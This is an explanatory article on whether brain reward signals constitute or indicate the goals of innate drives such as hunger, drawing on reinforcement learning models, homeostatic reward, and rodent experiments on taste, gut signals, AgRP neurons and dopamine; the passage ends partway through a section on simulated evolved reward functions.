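# Whether biological reward signals constitute or indicate the goals of innate drives such as hunger

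## What would it mean for a reward signal to constitute or to indicate hunger's goal?

Hunger, like thirst, is an innate drive, an inborn motivational state that arises from the body's regulation and moves an animal towards a certain kind of act. When a hungry person eats porridge, what neuroscientists call reward signals in the brain change what that person will do the next time they are hungry and porridge is available. The standard models of these signals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from the rewards its actions bring. Philosophers and modellers who use these models disagree about how the signals relate to hunger's goal, that is, to what a person is after in being hungry.

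Suppose the porridge eater skipped breakfast and it is now two in the afternoon. At least four things could be what the hunger was after:

- eating, the act of getting food into the mouth and swallowing it
- restored energy balance, a body that has its fuel back
- an end to the feeling, the gnawing and distraction of the last few hours
- the reward signal itself, the event in the brain that the porridge set off

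A meal usually provides all four, so the person doesn't have to choose between them. But one can occur without another. A feeding tube supplies energy without eating, and a drug that dulls appetite ends the feeling of hunger while the body remains as short of fuel as before.

### Constituting and indicating

In football, a ball's crossing the line constitutes a goal. *Determining the Outcome of a Match* (2026), the tenth of the Laws of the Game as published by England's Football Association, defines a goal as scored when the whole of the ball passes over the goal line, between the posts and under the crossbar, provided the scoring team has committed no offence. Once these conditions are met, there is no further fact to establish about whether a goal was scored. The crossing counts only because of the rules, so a ball that happens to roll between two jackets on an empty beach is not a goal.

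A thermometer reading indicates a patient's temperature, but the two are separate, and either can change without the other. If the thermometer is dipped in hot tea, the reading rises while the patient's temperature stays the same. An indicator can therefore be wrong, and it makes sense to ask how reliable it is.

Football has indicators too. *Details of all Law changes* (2024), a list of amendments for the 2024/25 season, requires goal-line technology to indicate a goal to the match officials within one second, for instance by vibrating the referee's watch. The referee's own signal can also be wrong. If the referee signals a goal before the ball has wholly crossed the line, the FA's text requires play to restart with a dropped ball, and the score does not change. Football therefore has an event that counts as scoring, rules that make it count, and signals that report it. Much of the argument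 about hunger is over which of these, if any, the brain's reward signals and reward system resemble.

### Reward signals, reward functions and value functions

A reward signal is a brain signal that, after an outcome, strengthens or weakens a behaviour or an estimate of value. Reinforcement learning models represent it as a single number, *r*. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that takes an action in one state and, one time step later, receives this number and enters a new state. The number represents the combined effect of many neural systems that respond to how good or bad things are, rather than the activity of a single pathway.

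The reward function is the rule that determines which reward signal follows each situation and bodily state. Sutton and Barto write one version of it as *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the expected reward when action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′. For hunger, the state has to include the condition of the body, so that the rule can give different rewards for porridge after a missed breakfast and the same porridge after a large lunch. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design*, an essay on what artificial agents might borrow from human motivation, summarizes part of the human reward function as "pain is bad, eating-when-hungry is good".

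A programmer writes a computer agent's reward function. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) points out that the source of an animal's reward function is much less clear, since nothing outside the animal rewards it for finishing a meal. Sutton and Barto presume that an animal's body computes its rewards, but they count this computation as external to the agent because the agent cannot change it at will. The "agent" in these models is only part of the animal. The claim that reward is the agent's goal is therefore about a learner inside the animal, and it takes a further argument to show that reward is also the goal of the whole animal or person.

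The value function is the learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to in the long run. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has high value because it leads to drinking. Reward and value can also conflict. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their reward function would rate the drug as good, but their value function rates it as bad, and their behaviour follows the value function.

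### How value is learned: a mouse, a tone and some cheese

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods for arriving at these estimates. The idea is to correct each prediction by the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. The simplest version has two lines:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + αδ

*V*(*s*) is the current estimate of the value of state *s*, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The prediction error δ is the difference between what the agent expected in *s* and what it expects after receiving *r* and arriving in *s*′. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

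In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx applies the rule to a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, with *r* = 1. His version leaves out γ and α, so the value of the sound jumps from 0 to 1 in a single trial. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the value rises gradually over several trials. In the 0.5 example, the sound is a tone whose value starts at 0, and each trial ends with the cheese, so *V*(*s*′) is 0 and γ has no effect.

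| Trial | *V*(tone) before | δ | *V*(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each trial halves the distance to 1. If the experimenter withholds the cheese on a fourth trial, *r* is 0, δ is −0.875, and the value of the tone falls to about 0.44.

Now suppose that after the three trials a light starts coming on just before the tone. No cheese arrives in the step from light to tone, so *r* is 0, but the tone already has a value of 0.875. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.39. The light gains value although no reward directly follows it. Grinding coffee beans gains its value in the same way.

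In the table, the cheese produces the same *r* on every trial, while δ shrinks towards zero as the mouse comes to expect the cheese. Experiments from the 1990s onwards, which Haas reviews, found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the temporal-difference model, changing when things go better or worse than expected. So the best-studied "reward signal" in the brain looks like δ rather than *r*. But anyone who proposes that hunger aims at the reward signal should mean *r*, because a fully expected lunch produces a δ of roughly zero, and it would be odd to conclude that such a lunch leaves hunger's goal unmet.

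### Two things a "goal" can be

De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two senses of "goal." A target state is a state of the world that an agent tries to bring about, such as having eaten. A success metric is the quantity the agent itself uses to judge outcomes as better or worse. If someone eats an ice cream, the eating may be a target state, while the success metric is the value that the resulting reward signal conveys. As the mouse model is usually understood, getting to the cheese is the target state and long-run reward is the success metric.

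The distinction between target states and the success metric differs from the one between means and ends. Opening the cupboard is a means to eating the porridge, but both are target states. The success metric helps explain how the person acquired those target states. On de Font-Reaulx's account, people are born with very few target states (suckling is one) and learn the rest from feedback, by estimating how much of the metric each state will bring. If the learning stops, an agent will keep pursuing the target states it already has, regardless of how much of the metric they would now bring.

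Eating, restored energy balance and an end to the feeling of hunger are all states that a person could try to bring about, so they seem to be possible target states. The reward signal seems more like a success metric. But the signal would be a target state if someone set out to stimulate their own brain to produce it, and energy balance would be a metric if an agent scored outcomes by how close they brought its body to balance. Still, if one person says the porridge was for "food" and another says "reward", they may not be disagreeing, because the first may be naming a target state and the second a success metric.

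Success here means success by the agent's standard, which may differ from a designer's. Sutton and Barto say that rewards define the agent's goal, and also that designers must take care that the rewards "truly indicate" what they want accomplished. These claims are consistent because the first is about the agent's goal and the second is about the designer's. A hungry animal has no designer with such wishes, so if reward indicates anything in its case, it must be something else.

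### Four readings

De Font-Reaulx traces the dispute to two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in living creatures. It should be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, since those signals update the estimates of value, and it should be what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve. In the textbook model, *r* meets both demands, and the readings differ over whether the same is true in animals. The mouse's three trials don't show which reading is correct, because the calculations are the same under each reading on every trial.

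On the strong constitutive reading, a drive's ultimate goal is the reward signal itself. This reading is based on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum, over time, of a number the agent receives. Food would then matter to a hungry person as a source of reward.

On the weak constitutive reading, hunger's goal is food, not the reward signal, but the brain's disposition to issue reward for food makes food the goal. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold a similar view about desire in general. According to the summary in *Desire's Own Reasons*, they think that to desire something is for one's reward system to constitute it as a reward. The reward system is then like the laws of football, which make a ball crossing the line count as a goal but are not what the players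 are aiming for.

Many disputes conflate the strong and weak readings, perhaps because "reward constitutes the goal" fairly describes both. The strong reading takes the goal to be the signal itself, while the weak reading takes it to be food. One objection is that a hungry person would then have to be satisfied with a button that triggers the signal but delivers no food. This objection applies only to the strong reading, because on the weak reading the button doesn't provide what the person's hunger aims at.

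On the evidential reading, the reward signal gives the agent evidence about a value distinct from the signal, roughly as a retinal signal gives it evidence about distance. De Font-Reaulx, who defends this reading, calls this value "basic value" and holds that the agent tries to estimate and maximise it without ever observing it directly.

On the causal reading, reward shapes which goals an agent acquires but neither defines nor indicates them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about artificial agents, Turner (2022) writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, and argues that such an agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake.

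## What does a hungry brain treat as rewarding?

In the mouse example, cheese simply had an *r* of 1. A real mouthful of food reaches the tongue, then the gut, and changes the activity of several groups of brain cells, some before the animal has swallowed. Since about 1950, experimenters have tried to find out which of these events act as rewards, mostly by giving rats and mice one part of a meal without the rest.

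### Sweetness without calories, food without taste

Researchers began by testing drive reduction, a theory the psychologist Clark Hull made famous in 1943. The theory holds that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a need, so food strengthens behaviour by relieving the animal's shortage of food.

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby offered hungry rats saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The rats drank it readily and learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to it, although it did not relieve their shortage of food. Sheffield and Roby argued that the sweet taste is rewarding in its own right. A defender of drive reduction could instead attribute its value to learning, because sweetness had come with calories ever since the rats' first milk, much as the tone had come with the cheese. But learned value should fade once sweetness keeps arriving without calories, and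 Sheffield and Roby argued that hungry rats do not lose interest in this way. Their argument assumes that saccharin has no useful effect inside the body, which some later researchers doubted.

Two years later, Neal Miller and William Kessen tested whether food could reward hungry rats that didn't taste it. They fitted the rats with a tube into the stomach and trained them in a T-shaped maze, where one side brought milk and the other brought salt water. Rats that received the milk straight into the stomach learned to choose the milk side, but rats that drank it learned faster. Miller's group also measured how much 14 cc of enriched milk reduced hunger. Rats worked less for food after milk in the stomach than after the same volume of salt water, and less still after drinking the milk.

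Both the mouth and the stomach seemed to contribute, but *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how the stomach's contribution proved harder to isolate than Miller's result suggests. In 1962 Epstein and Teitelbaum reported that rats would press a bar for liquid food delivered to the stomach through a tube in the nose. Garvin Holman could not reproduce this at first. He then noticed that the original food had been refrigerated, so the rats could feel it going down. When he warmed the food, or ran the tube under the skin to bypass the throat, few rats pressed, and those that did licked and gnawed the bar as if they were eating it. With a retractable bar that left little chance for licking, no rats pressed for the food alone. They did press when the food in the stomach came with a sip of saccharin too weak to make them press by itself.

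In a 1968 paper, Holman concluded that food in the stomach probably rewards bar pressing indirectly, by changing how rewarding the accompanying sensations in the mouth are. The paper's third experiment supports this. Rats drank one flavour of saccharin before receiving eggnog in the stomach and another before receiving water. When Holman later offered both flavours with no infusion, about 65% of what the rats drank in the first 20 minutes was the flavour that had preceded eggnog.

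More recent work with mice makes Holman's conclusion less certain. Hungry mice will lick a dry, odourless spout for small infusions of fat into the stomach, and they lick more when the fat is dilute, which keeps their hourly calorie intake roughly constant. Sclafani points out that Holman would have counted the licking as a sensation in the mouth, and that no one had yet repeated the mouse experiment with a retractable bar.

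Another difficulty for Hull's theory is that animals don't need to be hungry to learn a flavour preference. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum gave rats unlimited chow and paired one flavour with infusions of a starch-derived carbohydrate. The rats came to prefer that flavour 96% of the time, and the preference lasted for days or weeks after the infusions stopped. This kind of learning doesn't require a shortage, though relieving one may strengthen it.

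### A gut signal for glucose

In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (2020), Tan, Sisti and colleagues traced one such signal from the gut to the brain. They gave mice a bottle of glucose solution and a bottle of artificial sweetener, at concentrations the mice at first liked about equally. After 48 hours the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice bred without working sweet receptors made the same switch, although they couldn't taste the sugar. All the mice had food available throughout.

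Calories did not explain the switch. The mice also came to prefer MDG over the sweetener, although MDG is a glucose-like molecule that the body cannot use as fuel. They developed no such preference for fructose, which does supply calories. The difference seems to come from SGLT1, a protein in the gut wall that carries glucose and MDG into cells but not fructose. When glucose reaches the gut, cells of the vagus nerve respond within seconds and signal a region of the brainstem. In four mice, cutting the vagus nerve eliminated the brainstem response.

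In six mice, the researchers then silenced the brainstem cells that respond to sugar. These mice still chose sweet drinks over water, but never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. In another eight mice, the researchers used a drug to activate the cells whenever the mice drank a flavour they had disliked. That flavour's share of their drinking rose from 18% to 61%, while in eight mice whose cells did not respond to the drug it went from 19% to 21%. So sweetness is attractive without the gut signal, and the gut signal can make mice prefer a less sweet drink to a sweeter one.

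In nature, glucose in the gut nearly always provides the body with energy. But MDG activates the gut's glucose sensor without providing energy, and fructose provides energy without activating that sensor. If hunger's goal is to restore energy balance, the sensor's signal tracks that goal only approximately.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, later found a similar pathway for fat. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, traced the effect of gut glucose to the frontal cortex and found that it depended on SGLT1, the vagus nerve and dopamine. But the recordings in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* show the vagus nerve responding to sweeteners as well as sugars, whereas Tan's group found that fewer than 1% of the glucose-responsive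 cells reacted to the sweetener they used. The review *Learning of food preferences* also cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the vagus nerve's branches below the diaphragm had been cut. The vagus nerve is probably an important route but may not be the only one. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review, cautions that the animal results do not establish what determines children's choice of food.

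### Hunger neurons

The brain also signals a lack of food through AgRP neurons, which lie in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and become more active as an animal goes without food. Switching these neurons on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them makes a hungry mouse stop eating.

AgRP activity drops when a hungry mouse is given food, rather than staying high until a meal has replaced the missing energy, as had been assumed. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded the cells' activity through an optical fibre, using a protein that glows more brightly when the cells fire. They fasted mice overnight and then put a pellet of chow in the cage. The glow fell by 37%, mostly within about half a minute. On average, 96% of the fall happened before the mouse took its first bite.

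A rubber stopper of about the same size caused no fall in activity, and neither did chow when the mouse was already full. Peanut butter caused a fall of 54% in fasted mice and 24% in fed ones. When fasted mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not eat it, activity fell by 39%. The smell alone caused a fall of 12%, which had vanished within eight minutes. When the researchers took away a pellet after two minutes, activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen.

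This fast fall therefore depends on what food the mouse has detected, how appetising it is, and whether the mouse is likely to get it. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes this quick, temporary response to the sight and smell of food from a slower, sustained fall that depends on the calories the mouse eats.

#### Is the activity a punishment or a reward?

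If AgRP activity is unpleasant, a fall in it would be rewarding, and an animal would learn to repeat whatever caused the fall. Betley and colleagues argue for this in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). Their mice avoided having the neurons switched on, and came to prefer flavours and places paired with switching them off. This view revises Hull's theory by replacing a general drive with the activity of particular cells.

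The timing of the fall is awkward for this view. If the fall is the reward, a mouse gets nearly all of it before eating, and could get much of it by looking at peanut butter in a container, which leaves unexplained why the mouse eats at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice may learn from experience that the activity returns if they find food and don't eat it. This explanation would work if each fall counted as a reward and each rise as an equal penalty, because looking at food and then leaving it would bring a total reward of about zero.

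A year later, the same laboratory found evidence for a different explanation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) switched on the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, switched them off, and then offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. One minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour wait between the stimulation and the food reduced the effect only modestly. AgRP neurons can therefore drive a meal during which they are mostly inactive. A follow-up, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, attributes the lasting effect to NPY, a signalling molecule the neurons release.

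The 2016 experiments also suggest that the lasting effect is to make food more rewarding. On four days, the researchers stimulated the neurons for half an hour, then gave mice whichever of two calorie-free gels they liked less, strawberry or orange. The mice came to prefer that gel. Because it had no calories, they must have learned about its flavour or texture and not its value as fuel.

Mice would even press a lever to switch on their own AgRP neurons, which is surprising if the activity is unpleasant. But they did so only if food had been present while they learned to use the lever. Mice trained without food pressed no more than mice whose neurons did not respond to the light used to activate them. Betley's group had already found that mice would not press a lever to switch the neurons off. This is a problem for the view that mice work for relief from AgRP activity, since they should then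 press a lever that brings relief.

Thirst may work differently from hunger, so an account of reward that fits hunger may not fit every innate drive. Stimulating a group of thirst neurons made mice drink immediately, but an hour of stimulation before water was available did not change how much they drank later.

### Dopamine

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, argue that the negative and positive accounts of AgRP activity are both right. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, while switching AgRP neurons on. With no food present, average dopamine did not rise. The dopamine response to chow was much larger than usual, while the response to cocaine was smaller. AgRP activity also roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons,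 from 1.32 to 0.62 per second. On this account, hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding, so a mouse can avoid AgRP activity when there is no food and seek it out after learning that the activity comes with food.

On the standard view, the dopamine response represents the prediction error δ. In Wolfram Schultz's recordings from the 1990s, for example, once monkeys had learned that a light came before juice, their dopamine neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. The firing dipped if the juice then failed to arrive.

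Some of the 2026 results fit this account well. When Bacharach and colleagues gave mice unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets, the dopamine response was modest at first and much larger once the mice had tried them. δ should grow in this way, because the sight of a pellet has little learned value until the animal has eaten one.

Other results fit the prediction-error account less easily. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for only the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the next half-hour. Silencing the neurons for a five-minute period later in the meal had no effect. When the researchers silenced them only as a mouse approached food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less. If dopamine only drove learning, silencing the neurons should mainly affect behavior on later occasions, but here the effect came within the same meal. *Evolving Concepts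 of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) gives dopamine the more immediate role of making a reward "wanted" in the moment. The prediction-error account could still explain the results if silencing the neurons imitates a negative δ, and so teaches the mouse mid-meal that the food is disappointing, but then the mouse should probably have approached the food less often as well.

Researchers also disagree about dopamine's role in learning. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response grew with experience. A prediction error should not grow this way, since the sugar water never became less predictable.

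In 2025, Lechun Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues published evidence against the looking-back model. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then began giving them extra rewards. The dopamine response to the odour shrank if the extra rewards came without warning, but stayed the same if a different odour preceded them. A temporal-difference model could reproduce both results if it kept suitable track of the time between trials, but the looking-back model could not. The results are consistent with the prediction-error account, but that account is a family of models whose predictions depend heavily on what the animal is assumed to keep track of.

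Whichever side is right, dopamine release is a poor candidate for *r*. If it carries δ, the case of the fully expected lunch already rules it out. If it makes food wanted in the moment, it acts before the outcome that *r* is supposed to score. If it marks events whose causes are worth learning, it does not score those events. The events that feed into *r* are more likely to be among the signals from the mouth, the gut and the AgRP neurons.

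### If one signal were "the reward"

For each signal, the last column of the table below gives whichever of the four candidate goals would best describe what the animal seeks if that signal alone were "the reward". The choice is based on what normally produces the signal. On the strong constitutive reading, the goal in every row would be the signal itself. For dopamine, the table gives the signal itself even without that reading, because food, cocaine and many other things can produce dopamine, and no particular state of the body or the world stands out as its object.

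| Signal | What it tracks | Delay | Goal it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Taste, with or without calories | Immediate | Eating |
| Gut glucose signal | A nutrient, glucose, though MDG also triggers it | Seconds after glucose reaches the gut; a day or two to change a preference | Restored energy balance, but only roughly |
| Fast fall in AgRP activity | Expected food | Seconds, mostly before the first bite | An end to the feeling, if AgRP activity is what feels unpleasant |
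| Slow fall in AgRP activity | Calories eaten | Slower than the response to sight and smell, and longer-lasting | Restored energy balance |
| Boost that AgRP activity gives to food's reward | Energy deficit | Builds up over about 30 minutes of stimulation and outlasts it | Eating |
| Dopamine response to food | Expected food, amplified by deficit | Seconds | The reward signal itself |

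## If bodily balance or survival is the goal, what is reward for?

Sweetness, glucose in the gut and the fall in AgRP activity all track the body's energy supply, though some do so poorly. One old explanation for why they track it is that hunger's goal is bodily balance, and the brain uses reward to get the animal to restore it.

Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory was the most influential early version of the view that reward comes from relieving a bodily shortage. As Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) summarise it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, anything that regularly comes before that relief, like the sound of a fridge door, becomes rewarding too. Rats' taste for saccharin, which has no calories, was one problem for the theory, and curiosity was another. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to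 look out of a window. Animals also eat before they run short, when there is no drive to reduce.

Keramati and Gutkin revived the idea by combining it with reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Later modellers, including Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), have mostly kept their definition of reward.

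### Reward as a drop in bodily deviation

The model describes the body by a list of regulated variables *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The bodily deviation *D* is a single number for how far the whole list lies from its set points:

*D*(*H*) = (|*p*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*p*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Keramati and Gutkin call *D* the "drive", though it is a distance and not a motivational state. The constants *n* and *m* set how heavily large deviations count. If an outcome changes the body by *K*, its reward is the deviation before it minus the deviation after it:

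*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

In the simplest case, the energy store *h* is the only variable, its set point is 100, and *n* and *m* both equal 1, so *D* = |100 − *h*|. A bowl of porridge adds 6 units to *h*.

| Energy store before eating | *D* before | *D* after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 97 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The same porridge is rewarding, neutral or punishing depending on the body, as the reward function for hunger has to allow.

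This version is too simple in one respect, because the reward for the porridge is 6 whether the store is at 90 or at 50. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make *n* greater than *m*, and both greater than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the deviation for a single variable is the square of the shortfall, and the reward for the porridge is 84 at a store of 90 but 204 at a store of 80. Other needs also reduce the reward. If the animal at 90 is 20 units short of water as well, the reward for the porridge is only about 12. Real needs compete in a similar way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

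### Why seeking reward restores balance

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its bodily deviation over time. Write *D*₀ for the deviation now and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for the deviation after each later step. With discount factor γ, the total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Every later deviation appears twice. *D*₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)*D*₁. In the same way *D*₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γ*D*₂. Collecting the terms gives

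total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

Their proof covers courses of action that end at the set point, so the sum has no leftover final term. The animal can no longer change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can get more reward only by making the discounted sum of later deviations smaller.

Suppose the store is at 90, γ is 0.9, and a meal worth 10 is available. An animal that eats it at once gets a reward of 10. If it eats two steps later, the discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. The formula gives the same result. The animal that waits spends two steps at a deviation of 10, so the discounted sum of its deviations is 10 + 9 = 19, and 10 − 0.1 × 19 = 8.1.

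At γ = 1 the second term vanishes, and the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Eating at once earns 10. Letting the store fall to 20 and then eating back to 100 also earns 10, because the animal loses 70 and then gains 80. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future reward if reward is to keep them stable. They need to discount because they are rewarded for *changes* in deviation. An animal penalized for its deviation at every step would have reason to eat early even without discounting.

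With discounting, an animal that finds its shortage unpleasant at every moment and an animal that finds each reduction in the shortage rewarding will eat at the same times once they have learned. When they eat therefore can't show whether AgRP activity is a punishment or food is a reward.

The learner also needs no concept of death to avoid it. In one simulation, an agent began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it was never more than 40 units from the set point. Each step outwards brought a small punishment that made the agent less likely to take that step again, so it turned back long before reaching an extreme. On this account, reward guides the learner by indicating, after each outcome, whether the body is getting closer to balance, and the learner can stay alive without representing balance or survival.

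Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, doubt that a single number can always represent an animal's goal, because some needs act as limits rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal must gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk of attack at 5% a day. A field has plenty of food and a 10% risk, and a hedge has less food and no risk. The best plan is to choose between them by tossing a coin each morning. A reward function can include a penalty for risk, but whatever its size, either always choosing the field or always choosing the hedge does at least as well as the coin toss, so no reward function of the usual kind makes the coin toss the uniquely best plan. The argument applies to risk limits like this one, but probably not to survival itself, since a reward of 1 for each day alive would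 represent that goal well enough.

### When taste stands in for nutrients

Porridge takes hours to digest, yet dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain doesn't wait. It computes the reward from an estimate, *K̂*, of what the food will do for the body, based on taste and smell:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K̂*)

The body still changes by the true amount, *K*. In the simple version, starting with a store of 90, three bowls of porridge in a row give rewards of 6, then 2, then −6. A sweetener that tastes like 6 units but supplies none gives a reward of 6 for every serving, because the store never changes. The equivalence between reward and balance holds only while the estimate is right on average.

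An experiment that David McFarland published in 1969 fits this division between taste and body. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to use the yellow key. When he supplied water by both routes in various proportions, the animals stopped after a certain total, regardless of the route. So the animals needed water in the mouth to learn what to do, but the amount of water in the body determined when they had had enough.

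Keramati and Gutkin reproduce these results by setting *K̂* to zero for anything the animal can't taste. That is too strict for food, because mice lick a dry spout to get fat into the stomach, and a gut signal makes them prefer glucose to sweetener. It may also be too strict for water, since Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grove and others in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) emphasize digestion over taste. They argue that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, below awareness. Taste would then be a stand-in that digestion corrects.

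Very tasty food raises a more awkward problem. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* to the reward for such food, whatever the state of the body. When *D* is the square of the shortfall, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the amount the food supplies. A cake that supplies 6 units and carries a bonus of 24 will make an animal with a set point of 100 eat as if its set point were 102. The same equation also describes an animal that has a set point of 100 and underestimates its energy store by 2. So the animal could be aiming at 100 with a faulty reward, aiming at 102 successfully, or aiming at 100 while misjudging how full it is. Offering it plain porridge would help to separate these accounts, because a raised set point should make it overeat porridge too, while a bonus for cake shouldn't. But if cake is the only food,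 we can't tell from the animal's eating which level is its goal.

### Eating before the shortage

Hull's theory can't explain why an animal with no shortage would eat. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that an explanation must include what the animal learns about the food its surroundings will offer later, as well as the state of its body. They also object that in the 2014 model the body doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent at its set point need never eat again. In their version, the body's reserves run down continuously.

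Defining reward as a drop in deviation can produce early eating if the body uses up its energy store. Suppose the store is at 100 and the body burns 4 units per step. Porridge is available now, then there is no food for four steps, then there is enough food to return the store to 100.

| | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total discounted reward (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
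| Eats the porridge | 106 | 102 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 100 | −2.0 |
| Leaves it | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 100 | −2.9 |

The porridge brings an immediate reward of −6, but the animal that eats it does better overall. After a few such droughts, a learner will learn to eat beforehand. Keramati and Gutkin apply the same reasoning to rats that were given a warning cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections lowered the rats' temperature less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

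So the model can explain why animals eat early, but it implies that the early meal is unpleasant while it lasts. Yet most people enjoy lunch at noon, when they are in no measurable danger of running out of fuel. A modeller could say that the set point moves. In allostasis, the theory that the body regulates itself by prediction, an expected demand shifts the set point before the demand arrives. If the expected drought raises the set point to 106, eating the porridge at 100 gives a reward of 6, and lunch is pleasant again. This suits energy particularly well because, as *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* (2025) argues, an organism improves its chances of survival by minimising the risk of scarcity in advance. But "balance" now means whatever level the brain is currently steering towards. If the only evidence for that level is what the animal eats,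 explaining its eating by the goal of balance is nearly circular.

### The rewards evolution would choose

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that stability and survival could both serve reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice them for their young. If natural selection ultimately favours reproduction, one might expect it to have produced animals that find little besides reproduction rewarding. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this expectation in simulation.

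A learning agent lived out a simulated lifetime with a candidate reward function, and its score was the number of times it ate, which stood in for reproductive success. Each experiment repeated this with other candidates, 54,000 in the first experiment, to find the one whose agents ate most.

The first world was a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. Food in a box escaped unless the agent ate it in the single step after opening the lid. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 for having just eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave −0.05 for most hungry moments, but only −0.01 when a lid was half open. When there was no food, opening boxes brought the smallest penalty, so the agents kept doing it and had already learned how to open them when food arrived. They ate more over their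 lives than agents whose reward depended only on having eaten.

In the second world, a bird searched for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until it got there, and each time it ate one, the next appeared at the end of a different corridor.

| What earned reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
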